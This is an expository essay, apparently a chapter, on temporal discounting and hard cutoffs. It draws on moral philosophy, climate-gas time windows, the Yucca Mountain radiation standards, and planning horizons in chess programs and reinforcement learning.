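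Critics often cite a survey by Shane Frederick, published in 2003, as evidence that most people reject time preference. In it, 64 percent of respondents said that a death from pollution in 100 years was as bad as one next year. Lloyd points out that two deaths can be equally bad even if people have a stronger duty to prevent one of them. But the same survey also asked how many lives a programme would have to save in 100 years to match 100 lives saved this year. The median answer was 324, which implies a discount rate of about 1.2 percent a year. Frederick warned that the question may have suggested that later lives should count for less, and that respondents may have doubted that the later programme would work.

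Lloyd also thinks these intuitions are harder to dismiss as a failure of imagination than the preferences of Pigou's saver. People may struggle to picture themselves in old age, but the residents of both towns are strangers, and we can stipulate that life will be much the same in seventy years.

To explain why nearness matters, Lloyd considers everything a person could still affect, given that causes can't work backwards or faster than light. The person in the bunker and the residents of the first town have nearly the same events ahead of them. By the time the second missile fires, seventy years of those events will be over, so the residents of the second town will no longer have to consider them when working out their duties. Lloyd suggests that people who share more of this burden of consideration have stronger duties to each other, as friends or compatriots do. The argument covers only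 beings who can have duties, so it gives no reason to favour an animal that will suffer next year over one that will suffer in a century. Lloyd also admits having no general definition of how much two people's burdens overlap.

Even so, Lloyd rejects exponential discounting. Under any constant discount rate, saving one person today outweighs saving a billion people sufficiently far in the future, which Lloyd finds extremely implausible. Lloyd also holds that people have a general duty to save anyone they can, and that nearness only adds to it. The weight given to later lives must therefore level off above zero.

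This also rules out a hard cutoff. A cutoff at year 20 leads to Lloyd's implausible result in year 21, while exponential discounting with a factor of 0.95 leads to it only after about 400 years.

A discount weight that levels off can make planners reverse their choices. Suppose a life saved t years from now has a weight of 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.95^t, which falls from 1 towards 0.3. A planner who can save 10 lives in year 5 or 20 in year 30 first chooses the 20, because their weighted total is 9.0 against 8.4. If the choice is still open in year 5, the planner switches to the 10, because their weighted total is now 10 against 9.9. Lloyd accepts such reversals as a drawback of a plausible discount. They can give the earlier planner a moral reason to restrict its own later choices, though it knows that it will then be trying to do what is right.

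Beard and Kaczmarek, who also defend time preference, doubt that sharing a burden in Lloyd's sense creates any special duty. They argue that if people alive today had owned slaves, those people would share a duty of reparation that later generations could not, and that it would be absurd if this made them owe each other more.

Their own argument starts from the fact that help can't travel back in time. They imagine miners trapped in two shafts, A and B, joined by a one-way tunnel from A to B. They argue that someone in shaft A who can help one miner should favour those in A, because miners in B can also get help from rescuers in their own shaft. Similarly, people today can get help only from each other, while later people can get it from us and from their own contemporaries.

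The certain-knowledge test is awkward for this argument. In a footnote, Beard and Kaczmarek ask what would follow if a crystal ball showed that future people who could help others would not. They call this an important challenge and leave it for later work. If no rescuer in shaft B is going to help, the person in A has much less reason to favour A. Their case for time preference therefore seems to depend partly on a forecast of whether other people will help, and a planner could make that forecast directly.

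### A discount rate as shorthand for risk

*Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk* (Mintz-Woo 2019) defends a positive discount rate on welfare without claiming that welfare matters less because it comes later. The rate represents the chance that an event outside the planner's model will make the choice of policy irrelevant. The event's probability can't depend on the policy, and once it has happened, the rest of the future must be equally good or bad under every policy. In a choice between climate policies, human extinction from a cause unrelated to climate meets both conditions. A plague does not, because the number of its victims depends on the size of the population, which the policy may affect.

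Mintz-Woo estimates a rate of 0.12 percent a year for climate policy. Extinction contributes 0.1 percentage points. The chance that humanity leaves Earth adds 0.01, and the chance that people stay but live where the climate can't affect them, such as under domes, adds another 0.01. Mintz-Woo calls these estimates tentative.

The discount follows from the idea that a planner can treat an even chance of £10 as worth £5, although nobody will receive £5. Parfit complained that a time discount makes planners say that later harms are less important when they mean that the harms are less likely. Mintz-Woo finds this objection odd because a discount rate sets how an analyst should weight costs and benefits today, and the analyst can still hold that the later harm will matter just as much when it comes.

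That works if everyone remembers what the rate stands for, but this is easy to forget. The UK's 1 percent rate for catastrophic risk kept its name when its meaning changed, and anyone who read the old meaning into the new figure would have made the kind of mistake Parfit warned about.

The philosopher John Broome would rather list the possible futures, weight the value of each by its probability, and add up the results. Mintz-Woo agrees that this would be ideal and that both methods should give the same answer, but thinks the discount rate is easier to use. An analyst who lists every future has to decide how good or bad extinction would be, while one who uses the discount rate needs to know only that extinction would be equally bad whichever climate policy came before it. The discount rate is no use for policies meant to prevent extinction, since these fail the first condition.

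Broome also objects that discounting makes the value of an event depend on who is judging it. People who lived before Julius Caesar's wars would have had to count the two World Wars as less bad than Caesar's, because the World Wars lay some two thousand years further off. This seems absurd to us, and the earlier people could have foreseen that it would. Mintz-Woo replies that we know the World Wars happened, but for people in antiquity they were only a possibility, so it was reasonable for them to discount. This is a good defence of discounting for risk, but it does not justify a planner who would discount the wars even after learning for certain that they would happen.

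Broome's objection is a problem for a hard cutoff meant as a moral weight. Under a rolling twenty-year cutoff, people before Caesar would give the World Wars no weight, while people in 1900 would give full weight to the first and none to the second. A fixed-date cutoff avoids this disagreement if people at every date accept the same last year, but then those who live after that year must accept that their own welfare counts for nothing.

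### How close anyone comes to defending a hard cutoff

None of these defenders of discounting proposes a hard cutoff as a basic moral weighting. Their proposals can be compared by asking how much each counts a billion lives in year 500:

| Weighting | A billion lives in year 500 count as |
|---|---|
| No discount | 1 billion |
| Mintz-Woo's 0.12 percent | about 550 million |
| Mogensen's minimum weight of 1/500 | at least 2 million |
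| Constant 1.5 percent | about 585,000 |
| Constant 5 percent | about a fortieth of one life |
| Hard cutoff at year 20 | 0 |

Lloyd gives no figure for the level at which the weight should settle, but it has to be above zero. Mintz-Woo's total is below a billion only because the policy may make no difference. It would be the full billion if the planner knew that the lives depended on its choice. William Nordhaus used the 1.5 percent rate for pure time preference in later work on climate change.

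Other defences of discounting also describe reasons that weaken gradually. Lloyd mentions Avner de-Shalit, who ties duties to how far people in different generations belong to the same moral community. Duncan Purves argues that later people are more likely to owe their existence to a policy, and so to have some reason to be glad of it. Lloyd also cites Daniel Farber and Joseph Heath, who may accept that one life today could outweigh a billion lives if these were distant enough, but this claim is much weaker than a defence of a cutoff.

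The view closest to a moral cutoff is that only people already alive matter. Howarth (2011), in *Intergenerational Justice*, describes a milder view, presentism, which emphasises the interests of present generations and denies future ones full moral standing. Beard and Kaczmarek report the strictest version of the cutoff, in which future welfare stops having value for us once everyone now alive has died, but they find less extreme views more plausible.

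They suggest that someone who holds the strict view should discount at the human death rate, about 0.8 percent a year. This illustrates Parfit's second objection. At a constant 0.8 percent, year 100 has a weight of 0.45, although nearly everyone now alive will be dead by then. The true share of survivors would fall slowly at first, then steeply, and reach zero after about 120 years. That curve resembles a hard cutoff, but the strict view excludes people because they aren't alive now, whatever the date. A baby born next year never counts, even in year 2, while a child who is five today still counts in year 90.

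## Official time limits read as discount rates, 1990 to 2026

Few philosophers defend giving no moral weight to anything that happens after a fixed date, but governments have written several cutoffs into their rules. Climate negotiators compare greenhouse gases over a hundred-year period, and the United States once set a ten-thousand-year limit for a nuclear waste repository in Nevada. The people who chose or defended each limit left a record of their reasons.

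### How a window compares two gases

A tonne of methane traps far more heat than a tonne of carbon dioxide, but methane lasts only about twelve years on average, while much of the carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries. Anyone who wants to trade cuts in one gas against cuts in the other needs an exchange rate. The usual one is the global warming potential, or GWP. It adds up the extra heat that a tonne of a gas traps over H years and divides the result by the same sum for carbon dioxide:

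GWP = heat trapped by a tonne of the gas in years 0 to H ÷ heat trapped by a tonne of carbon dioxide in years 0 to H

Heat trapped after year H, the end of the window, is not counted. Lengthening the window from 20 to 100 years adds only about a quarter to the heat counted for methane, because most of the methane has gone by year 20, but it nearly quadruples the heat counted for carbon dioxide. A tonne of methane therefore counts as about 84 tonnes of carbon dioxide over 20 years and about 28 over 100. If a gas company can spend the same money on stopping a one-tonne methane leak or on avoiding 50 tonnes of carbon dioxide, it should fix the leak under the 20-year window and cut the carbon dioxide under the 100-year window.

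The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, analysed time windows of 20, 100 and 500 years in its first report in 1990. *A quantitative approach to evaluating the GWP timescale through implicit discount rates* (Sarofim and Giordano, 2018) suggests that 100 years became standard partly because it was the middle figure. The IPCC later wrote that no scientific argument favours 100 years over other choices.

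The 100-year window is a rolling cutoff that restarts with each emission. Heat trapped in 2128 counts if the gas is emitted in 2030 but not if it is emitted in 2026, even though the heat affects people in 2128 equally.

Still, a GWP only sets the exchange rate between gases, not how much a country cuts in total. A country that cuts carbon dioxide for the sake of the first hundred years also helps people in year 101. The time window affects those people mainly through the choice of gas, because a shorter window shifts effort towards methane, whose warming will mostly have faded by then.

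### A zero discount rate and an infinite one

The GWP can be derived from economics as well as from physics. *A unifying framework for metrics for aggregating the climate effect* (Tol and colleagues, 2012) starts from the global damage potential, which compares gases by the harm they do. To calculate it, an analyst multiplies the damage that an extra tonne of gas causes in each future year by the discount function D(t), adds up the results and divides by the same total for carbon dioxide.

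Four simplifications turn this measure into the GWP:

1. The sum stops at year H.
2. The discount rate is zero until then.
3. Damage is proportional to the heat trapped.
4. The amounts of greenhouse gas already in the air stay constant.

Tol and colleagues say that none of these assumptions is valid in principle, and that how much they distort the figures depends on the case. The first two together amount to a hard cutoff at H.

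According to the paper, an analyst might arrive at that cutoff by setting the discount rate to zero, because they consider discounting unethical or any particular rate too controversial, and then stopping at H because the far future is very uncertain. The paper adds in a note that the discount rate in the final year is then infinite.

Uncertainty is a weak justification for the 100-year cutoff, because a forecast for year 101 is hardly less reliable than one for year 99. In Sarofim and Giordano's simulation, the warming from a release of carbon dioxide is still at 51 percent of its peak after 100 years and is fading slowly.

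### Which discount rate matches the window?

Sarofim and Giordano asked what ordinary discount rate would give the same exchange rate between methane and carbon dioxide as the window does. They simulated separate releases of 28.3 million tonnes of each gas in 2011 and calculated how much remained in the air in each year to 2500, how much heat it trapped and how far it warmed the planet. They assumed that each year's damage was proportional to the size of the world economy and to the square of the warming. Then they discounted the damage at rates from 0.5 to 15 percent, divided methane's total by carbon dioxide's, and looked for the window that gives the same ratio.

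At a 3 percent discount rate, with central assumptions, a tonne of methane does as much discounted damage as 24.8 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The methane does more harm than the carbon dioxide for the first 42 years, and less after that.

They repeated the calculation for 972 combinations of assumptions about emissions, growth, damage and the climate. The median discount rate for a 100-year window was 3.3 percent, with the middle half of results between 2.7 and 4.1 percent. For a 20-year window the median was 12.6 percent, higher than any rate they knew of in published climate analysis.

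Mallapragada and Mignone (2019), in *A theoretical basis for the equivalence between physical and economic climate metrics*, found similar figures for the long window but lower figures for the short one. The last column of the table gives the rates for a constant stream of welfare, calculated with the earlier 1/T rule.

| Window | Sarofim and Giordano | Mallapragada and Mignone | Constant stream |
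|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 12.6% (11.1 to 14.6) | about 7% or more | 5% |
| 38 years | 7% | | 2.6% |
| 100 years | 3.3% (2.7 to 4.1) | about 3% | 1% |
| 118 years | 3% | | 0.8% |

The disagreement about the 20-year window is smaller than it looks, because Mallapragada and Mignone wrote "or greater" after their 7 percent, which leaves room for 12.6 percent. The matching rate also changes much faster when the window is short. In Sarofim and Giordano's results, cutting 18 years from a 118-year window raises the rate by 0.3 percentage points, while cutting 18 years from a 38-year window raises it by 5.6. Two modestly different models could therefore give nearly the same rate for 100 years and very different rates for 20.

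The most likely sources of such a difference are economic growth and how steeply damage rises with temperature, because these affected Sarofim and Giordano's results most. Mallapragada and Mignone used a climate model in which warming changes how much carbon the land and oceans absorb, but this seems less likely to be the cause. Removing such feedbacks from the carbon dioxide figures shifted Sarofim and Giordano's windows by less than 1 percent.

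### Why 100 years can mean 1 percent or 3

The 100-year window matches a higher rate for these two gases than for a constant stream because climate damage grows with the economy. More of the damage therefore falls in later years, and a higher discount rate is needed to give those years as little weight as the window does. When Sarofim and Giordano held the economy at a constant size, the rate matching the 100-year window fell from 3.3 to 1.2 percent.

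The time window that best matches a discount rate also depends on the gas. At 3 percent, it is 115 years for HFC-134a, which lasts about 13 years. No window gives nitrous oxide, which lasts about 121 years, as much weight as its discounted damage would justify. PFC-14 lasts 50,000 years, and the 100-year window gives it only 62 percent of the weight its discounted damage would justify. A regulator who applies one window to all these gases is in effect discounting them at different rates.

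The 3.3 percent is a discount rate on money damages in a growing economy, and it would also be a mistake to read it as the rate at which climate negotiators discount people. The Ramsey rule splits such a rate into pure time preference and a growth term, μg. In Sarofim and Giordano's central scenario, income per head grows by roughly 2.1 percent a year this century. If μ is 1, growth accounts for 2.1 points and leaves 1.2 for pure time preference. If μ is 1.5, growth accounts for almost all of the 3.3 percent, and if μ is 2, pure time preference would have to be negative.

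In one of their own experiments, they set pure time preference at 0.01 percent a year, practically zero, and let the discount rate depend on growth, starting at about 5 percent and falling later. The matching window was 135 years. Somebody who values all generations almost equally but expects later ones to be much richer could therefore accept a window close to the official one.

The 20-year window is harder to explain by growth alone. Its implied rate of 12.6 percent would require a μ of about 6, which would mean that an extra pound does only one sixty-fourth as much good for someone twice as rich, and few people believe that. But advocates of the short window mostly argue from urgency and the danger of tipping points, and some want the 20-year figure reported beside the 100-year one, so the implied rate is a poor guide to their moral views too.

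Sarofim and Giordano concluded that 100 years is a reasonable window if 3 percent is a reasonable rate. The US government took its 3 percent from bond yields, not from ethics. According to an article from the Cato Institute, officials in 2003 used the average inflation-adjusted yield on ten-year government bonds over the previous thirty years. Yields later fell, and the Biden administration used 2 percent to estimate climate damage. By Sarofim and Giordano's method, a 2 percent rate implies a window longer than 118 years. The reasonable window would then have lengthened because bond yields fell, even if nobody had come to care more about people in the next century.

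### Windows that end when warming peaks

A time window can also be justified without a discount rate. The aim of the UN climate convention is to keep climate change below a dangerous level, and Tol and colleagues argue that a measure built on costs and benefits doesn't suit that aim. If the goal is to stay under a temperature limit at the lowest cost, gases should be compared by how much each adds to the temperature when the limit is close.

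Abernethy and Jackson (2021), in *Global temperature goals should determine the time horizons*, based the window for comparing greenhouse gases on the year in which warming would peak. Using 213 scenarios in which global temperature peaks, they fitted a line relating the height of the peak to its year. On this line, warming peaks at 1.5 °C in about 2045 and at 2 °C in about 2079. Counting from 2021, they recommended windows of 24 and 58 years, though the scenarios varied enough that the first could be anything from 7 to 41. A tonne of methane then counts as 75 tonnes of carbon dioxide for the 1.5 °C goal and 42 for the 2 °C goal, compared with 28 under the 100-year window.

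These cutoffs have fixed dates. The window for 1.5 °C ends in 2045, so by 2026 it has shrunk to 19 years, and methane's weight keeps rising as the date approaches. The cutoff is not a judgment about the worth of people in 2046, and Abernethy and Jackson expect governments to have adopted new goals, with new windows, by then.

But a plan that stops at the peak has the same problem as a savings plan with no required final stock. Sarofim and Giordano point out that as the date gets closer, such a plan favours cutting short-lived gases, which is best for the target year but worse for every year after it. A country could meet the 2045 goal by plugging methane leaks while still emitting carbon dioxide that warms the planet for centuries. Abernethy and Jackson would prevent this by first limiting total emissions strictly enough to keep the long-term goal within reach. That limit serves as a terminal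 value, and the window would be hard to defend without it.

The official rules still use the rolling window. At COP24, a UN climate conference, countries agreed to use the 100-year GWP as the common metric for carrying out the Paris Agreement, according to Abernethy and Jackson. They welcome a shared standard but note that two emission paths with identical totals under this metric can cause warming that differs by as much as 0.17 °C.

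### Ten thousand years at Yucca Mountain

Radioactive waste is a sharper test because much of the harm may come long after any familiar horizon. In 2001 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set limits for a planned store under Yucca Mountain in Nevada, which was to hold 70,000 tonnes of waste. For the first 10,000 years, the undisturbed store could expose a hypothetical neighbour, living much as people nearby do today, to no more than 15 millirem of radiation a year. (Americans get about 300 from natural sources.) The Department of Energy also had to calculate and publish the highest dose after year 10,000, but no limit applied to it, so even a forecast of 16,000 millirem in year 10,001 would not have breached the standard.

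The 10,000-year limit mattered because the department expected the waste containers to last so long that most of the radioactive material would not reach populated areas within that period. The EPA admitted that this alone seemed to call for a longer period. Congress had told the agency to follow the advice of the National Academy of Sciences, which had reported in 1995 that the greatest risk might come tens or hundreds of thousands of years after disposal. The Academy found "no scientific basis" for stopping at 10,000 years and recommended assessing the repository's safety at the time of greatest risk, within about a million years.

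The EPA kept its 10,000-year limit mainly because of uncertainty. It doubted that anyone could base a licence on forecasts covering several ice ages and perhaps human evolution. It also pointed out that its other waste rules, and many foreign programmes, used the same limit. It had chosen 10,000 years for its general nuclear waste rule partly because all the sites it examined looked about equally safe over only 1,000 years. That is a good reason to look beyond 1,000 years, and an equally good reason to look beyond 10,000 at a site where the containers may hold until then.

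Uncertainty about people justifies the cutoff even less well. The Academy thought human activity was predictable for decades, or at most a few hundred years, so this uncertainty would justify a limit around year 300. The EPA had dealt with it by telling the department to assume that society and human biology stay as they are, an assumption it could also have made for year 100,000.

In July 2004 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down the limit on a narrow statutory ground. The Energy Policy Act of 1992 required standards "based upon and consistent with" the Academy's findings, which the EPA had openly rejected. The judges added that the case might have been very different if the EPA had started from the Academy's advice and adjusted it for policy reasons, and that Congress could still authorise a different rule. They did not decide what anyone owes to people in year 20,000.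 The environmental groups could sue because of harm to a living member, whose home was eighteen miles from the mountain. The court held that having the waste buried nearby was harm enough, even if nothing leaked for thousands of years.

### Uncertainty or lesser concern?

The replacement rule shows more about the agency's reasons, because the agency now had to set a limit for the distant future. EPA's *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (2008) kept the dose limit at 15 millirem for the first 10,000 years and set it at 100 from then until year 1,000,000. The agency had first proposed 350 for the later period. NIRS, a campaign group that had joined the earlier lawsuit, called the proposal a "double standard" and a violation of fairness between generations.

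The EPA described uncertainty as the overriding reason for its old cutoff, and it supported the new, looser limit with a calculation. It modelled a hypothetical nuclear waste store that gave an average dose of 15 millirem in year 10,000, then followed the dose to its peak. By then, the spread between low and high dose estimates had widened about a hundredfold. The agency concluded that a 15-millirem limit so far ahead would not protect people meaningfully better than a higher one, because the models aren't precise enough to distinguish between such small doses.

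This doesn't settle the matter in the agency's favour, because a wider spread contains worse outcomes as well as better ones. A regulator who wanted the same confidence of staying below 15 millirem would ask for a safer store. The agency would have lost nothing by keeping the limit at 15 if the models are too imprecise to distinguish it from 100, but if they are even slightly more precise than that, the higher limit accepts more risk for later people.

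The EPA also gave a reason unrelated to forecasting doses. It did not question the obligation to future generations, but saw no consensus on how long that obligation lasts or whether it changes over time. This reasoning comes closer to caring less about future people, or at least to permitting it. However, 100 millirem is the overall limit for public exposure that international experts consider protective today. The 10,000-year cutoff therefore rested mostly on uncertainty, with a good deal of administrative convenience, while the looser limit that replaced it rested partly on doubt about how much the present owes future generations.

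The rule raises the limit from 15 millirem to 100 after 10,000 years, which is a little like giving a dose 15 percent of its former weight. Spread over those 10,000 years, that reduction would be a discount rate of about 0.02 percent a year, far below the 3 percent common in climate analysis. But the rule imposes the whole reduction at once, so people in year 10,001 have much weaker protection than people in year 9,999.

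The rule still has a hard cutoff at a million years, so no limit applies to a dose that peaks later. The EPA chose that cutoff because the Academy thought the geology was predictable for about that long. A nearby fault slips about 0.02 millimetres a year, which adds up to 20 centimetres in 10,000 years but 20 metres in a million. Some commenters wanted a longer period, perhaps ten million years. The agency replied that a licensing decision needs a definite end, because otherwise the parties could argue forever about when the dose will peak.

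## Machines that look a fixed number of steps ahead, 2010 to 2026

Chess programs also look only a limited number of moves ahead, mostly because they run out of time to calculate. A program that looks six moves ahead may take a pawn on the second move and then lose a rook on the seventh. To anyone watching, it seems to give quick gains more weight than later losses. Writers on artificial agents have disagreed about whether such a program discounts the future.

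One view is that a finite planning horizon does act as a hidden discount rate, because events beyond the last move a program examines have no weight in its choice. A program with more computing power looks further ahead and so seems less impatient. The opposing view is that how much an agent cares about later events is separate from how far ahead it should calculate, and should be settled first. A chess program aims to win, and a win on move fifty counts as much as a win on move five. On this view, a program that looks only a few moves ahead has an aim with no discount but pursues it badly.

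Much of this is a disagreement about the word "discounting". The program's behaviour looks like discounting but its aim includes none, so it is an as-if discounter. But more computing power doesn't always settle how far ahead to look. Suppose a robot sorts 100 parcels an hour and will do so indefinitely. It could stop for 100 hours for a refit that would make it 1 percent faster. It would lose 10,000 parcels during the refit and then gain one an hour, so it would need 10,000 hours of work to make up the loss. The robot would reject the refit if it looked 5,000 hours ahead and accept it if it looked 20,000 hours ahead. Both calculations are trivial, so a shortage of computing power can't explain the choice of cutoff, and somebody has to decide how much later parcels count. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists another possible aim, the long-run average reward per step. A robot with that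 aim would accept the refit even if it took a century, because a one-off loss doesn't change an average over endless time.

### What happens at the last move

A chess program starts from the current position and lists its legal moves, the opponent's replies to each, its own replies to those, and so on. The number of moves it follows is its search depth. If every position allows 30 moves, there are 729 million ways to play the next six moves and nearly 22 billion ways to play the next seven. Programs skip lines that look pointless, but they still have to stop at some depth.

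Moral problems can grow just as quickly. In *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, Stenseke (2023) illustrates the difficulty with a salad bar whose thirty ingredients make over a billion possible salads. Someone who imagined one a second would need about 34 years to find the best. Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible, partly because the number of possible plans grows in a similar way.

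At the last move it examines, the program usually can't determine who will win, so it estimates how good the position is. This estimate is the program's terminal value. The program then works backwards from it, assuming each side picks its best move.

Suppose the estimate only counts pieces, with a pawn worth 1 and a rook worth 5. The line that wins a pawn and then loses a rook on move seven scores +1 at move six. If the estimate also subtracts the value of a trapped rook, the same line scores −4. Both searches stop at move six, but the second score includes the loss on move seven. With a perfect estimate, a program could look one move ahead and play as well as one that searched to the end of the game.

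A poor estimate can do more harm than ignoring later moves. Suppose a program that looks six moves ahead is certain to lose its rook on move six, but can delay the loss until move eight by giving up a pawn. If it accepts the loss, the line scores −5. If it gives up the pawn, the line scores −1 because the rook is still on the board at move six, though the program will eventually lose 6 points. Chess programmers call this the horizon effect. A planner with a discount factor of 0.95 per move would give up less than half a pawn for that delay, but a program with a hard cutoff will give up almost anything worth less than the rook. Similarly, a waste planner with a cutoff at year 20 has a reason to spend money delaying a leak from year 20 to year 21.

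Many programs reduce the problem by searching further when a capture is pending, so that they estimate quiet positions. Stopping where the estimate is reliable makes more sense than after a fixed number of moves.

A program that scores all wins equally can also fail to finish a won game. If it can force checkmate in three moves, it may have a quiet move that leaves the same checkmate available next turn. Both moves score as wins, so a program with a rolling cutoff could postpone the checkmate indefinitely. Programmers therefore usually score quicker wins slightly higher. In the code this looks just like pure time preference, but its purpose is to make the program complete the win.

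### Changing the risks or the computer

Researchers can find out why an agent discounts by changing its risks or resources and seeing whether the discounting changes. For example, a chess program that stops at six moves because it runs out of time will look further ahead on a faster computer.

A machine with a discount written into its goal would behave differently. The LessWrong commenter EulersApprentice, in *All of EulersApprentice's Comments + Replies*, argues that such an AI would have no reason to make itself more patient, because patience would mean giving up the early results its goal favors. A faster computer would only make it better at getting early results.

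The test also works for risk. Suppose a robot has a 5 percent chance of breaking down at each step, and the weight it gives to later rewards falls by 5.95 percent a step. Engineers then reduce the chance of a breakdown to 1 percent. If all the discounting came from risk that the robot had overestimated, a robot with the correct estimate would now discount at 1 percent. If the rate instead falls to 1.99 percent, risk explains about half of what is left. The other half was there before the change (the weight per step was 0.95 × 0.99 and is now 0.99 × 0.99) and may be pure time preference. A fall in the discount rate therefore doesn't show that risk explains all the discounting.

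A rate that stays the same is harder to interpret. Designers often give a machine a single discount factor, which, as Fedus and colleagues point out, is consistent with believing that the hazard is constant and exactly known. If the hazard falls and the factor doesn't, the machine may just be using an old forecast it cannot update. Likewise, a program coded to search to a depth of six will still stop at six on a faster computer. In such cases we have to ask whether the designers would change the number if reminded of it.

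Parfit's argument suggests testing whether a planner takes distant outcomes into account when they are known for certain. Chess programs do well on this test. Many have tables of solved endings, and they use a table's result even when the win is far beyond their search depth.

### How much a cutoff can lose

The theory of artificial agents often treats a cutoff as one discount function among many. In reinforcement learning, a machine learns by trial and error to collect reward, a number that its designer attaches to outcomes. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, which builds on Lattimore and Hutter's work, includes a table of discount functions and their effective horizons. An effective horizon is the number of steps after which only a chosen small fraction of the remaining weight is left. With that fraction set at 1 percent, the horizons are:

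| Weighting | At the start | After 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-date cutoff at step 100 | 99 steps | 50 steps |
| Rolling cutoff of 100 steps | 99 | 99 |
| Exponential, factor 0.95 | 90 | 90 |
| Exponential, factor 0.99 | 459 | 459 |
| Hyperbolic | none | none |

Some researchers use "effective horizon" for a shorter span. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) defines it as 1/(1 − γ), which is 20 steps when the discount factor γ is 0.95. An agent with that discount factor still gives rewards at step 21 more than a third of full weight.

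For an exponential discounter, it is possible to work out the most that a cutoff can cost. Let g be the discount factor and R the largest reward available in any one step, and suppose that no reward is negative. If a planner stops after T steps, the discounted value of everything it leaves out is at most

g^T R + g^(T+1) R + g^(T+2) R + … = g^T R/(1 − g)

Suppose the planner picks the plan that is best over the first T steps. Over those steps, its plan does at least as well as the plan that is best overall. The best overall plan can do better only afterwards, and by no more than the sum above, so the planner loses at most g^T R/(1 − g) by stopping early. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proves the same upper bound, with R equal to 1, for the error from estimating an endless discounted total over a finite number of steps.

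With a discount factor of 0.95 and rewards of at most 1 per step, an infinite future is worth no more than 20. Stopping after 90 steps loses at most 0.2, so those steps keep 99 percent of the total weight. Stopping after 20 loses up to 7.2. A cutoff at step 90 therefore adds almost nothing to the neglect that the discount factor already causes, and an objection on behalf of people at step 91 should be aimed at the discount factor.

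The limit is only useful if R is fairly small. In the choice between saving ten lives in year 5 and a hundred in year 30, R is at least 100. With a cutoff at year 20, the formula allows a loss of up to 717 lives, which gives no assurance. The exponential planner has to look 149 years ahead to be sure of losing less than one life. No cutoff is safe if there is no upper limit to the value possible in a single year.

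If a planner doesn't discount, g is 1 and there is no limit to how much value it can miss by looking only T steps ahead. Two plans may be identical up to step T and then differ by R at every later step, so the total difference between them grows without bound.

But the undiscounted planner can still stop early without much loss if its choices make less and less difference. Suppose the largest difference it can make starts at R and shrinks to 0.3 of its size at each step. After five steps, all the remaining differences add up to at most 0.3^5 R/0.7, about a third of 1 percent of R. This is the formula above with 0.3 in place of g, but here the 0.3 describes how the world responds to the planner's choices, as in an economy with strongly diminishing returns, rather than how much later people matter.

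A good estimate of the value remaining after step T also limits the loss. If the estimate is never wrong by more than e, an undiscounted planner that adds it to the value of the first T steps loses at most 2e, whatever T is, because it could overrate the plan it picks by e and underrate the best one by e. This is why a chess program can play well with a short search, and why improving the estimate may be a better use of effort than searching a few moves further.

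Hyperbolic weights cause trouble here because their sum is infinite. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) avoids this by choosing a step T and requiring the weights after it to keep falling at least as fast, proportionally, as they do at T. Under the standard hyperbola with k = 0.1, the weight falls by about 3.2 percent at step 20. If it keeps falling at that rate, the weight is 0.024 instead of 0.091 at step 100, and practically zero instead of 0.0099 at step 1,000. The change is meant to make the mathematics work, but if the weights were applied to people's welfare, it would remove nearly all concern for anyone at step 1,000.

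### Does a finite horizon avoid the distortions of discounting?

A designer who worries that exponential discounting will distort a machine's choices might prefer a hard cutoff, which weights every step up to T equally.

Discounting can distort a planner's choices. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026) gives an example in which a planner can either reach its goal in five steps, at costs of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 with no further cost afterwards, or circle forever at a cost of 1 per step. Without discounting, reaching the goal costs 15 and circling costs an infinite amount. With a discount factor of 0.9, reaching the goal costs 11.4 and circling costs 10, so the planner never reaches the goal.

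A hard cutoff at ten steps leads to the same mistake. Circling for ten steps costs 10 and reaching the goal costs 15, so the planner circles. If the cutoff rolls forward, the planner repeats this calculation each time it comes round and circles for ever, even though it counts the cost of all ten steps in full. To choose the goal, it needs a cutoff of more than 15 steps or a large enough terminal cost for ending anywhere else, while the discounter needs a factor above about 0.92. Both fail in this example because they are too short-sighted.

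A cutoff can also make a plan look better than it is by ending at a convenient moment. Samiei and colleagues describe a choice between two paths. The left path pays 10 at once. The right path pays nothing at first, then 50, then −50. A planner with a hard cutoff would score them like this:

| Steps examined | Left | Right | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | left |
| 2 | 10 | 50 | right |
| 3 | 10 | 0 | left |

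Looking two steps ahead is worse than looking one step ahead, because the planner counts the gain but not the loss that follows. Discounting has a similar effect here. Samiei and colleagues find that it favors the left path at very low and very high discount factors, and the right path from about 0.28 to 0.72.

Discounting doesn't always introduce a bias either. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that every problem that ends after a fixed number of steps has a threshold below 1, and that any discount factor above this threshold leads to a plan that is also best without discounting. Suppose a task gives a reward of either 10 at step 5 or 11 at step 10 and then ends. With any discount factor above roughly 0.981, waiting for the 11 is the better plan. Above the threshold, discounting only breaks ties, by favouring the quicker of two equally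 good plans.

A finite horizon avoids the distortion caused by discounting if the task ends at T, because the cutoff then describes the task accurately. If the world continues after T, a finite horizon replaces the gradual bias of discounting with a sudden one.

### Tasks that end and tasks that someone interrupts

Engineers often teach a simulated robot to walk by running the simulation for, say, 1,000 steps, then resetting it and starting again. They call each run an episode. The limit keeps training varied, but the robot is meant to keep walking beyond it, so engineers have to decide whether training should treat the world as continuing after the last step.

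In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Fabio Pardo and colleagues distinguished tasks that really end at the time limit from tasks that continue past it. If a task does end there, the best action depends on the time left, so the machine needs that time as an input. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains that the time left matters because fewer decisions remain near a deadline. For example, a footballer with a minute left should take shots that would be foolish earlier in the match.

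When engineers interrupt a task that could have continued, Pardo and colleagues add the estimated value of the last state to the reward. Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 for every step it stays upright, with a discount factor of 0.99. Walking indefinitely is worth 100. If the training program treats the interruption as the end of the task, the final step of a perfect walk is worth only 1. The same stride is worth nearly 100 early in the run, and the robot can't predict this difference unless the time is one of its inputs.

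The distinction is useful outside robotics. Harrod's atomic explosion would end the task of saving, but the task continues after the last year of a five-year plan. A planner who treats the end of the plan as the end of the task will use up whatever it should have left behind, even if it has no preference for earlier years.

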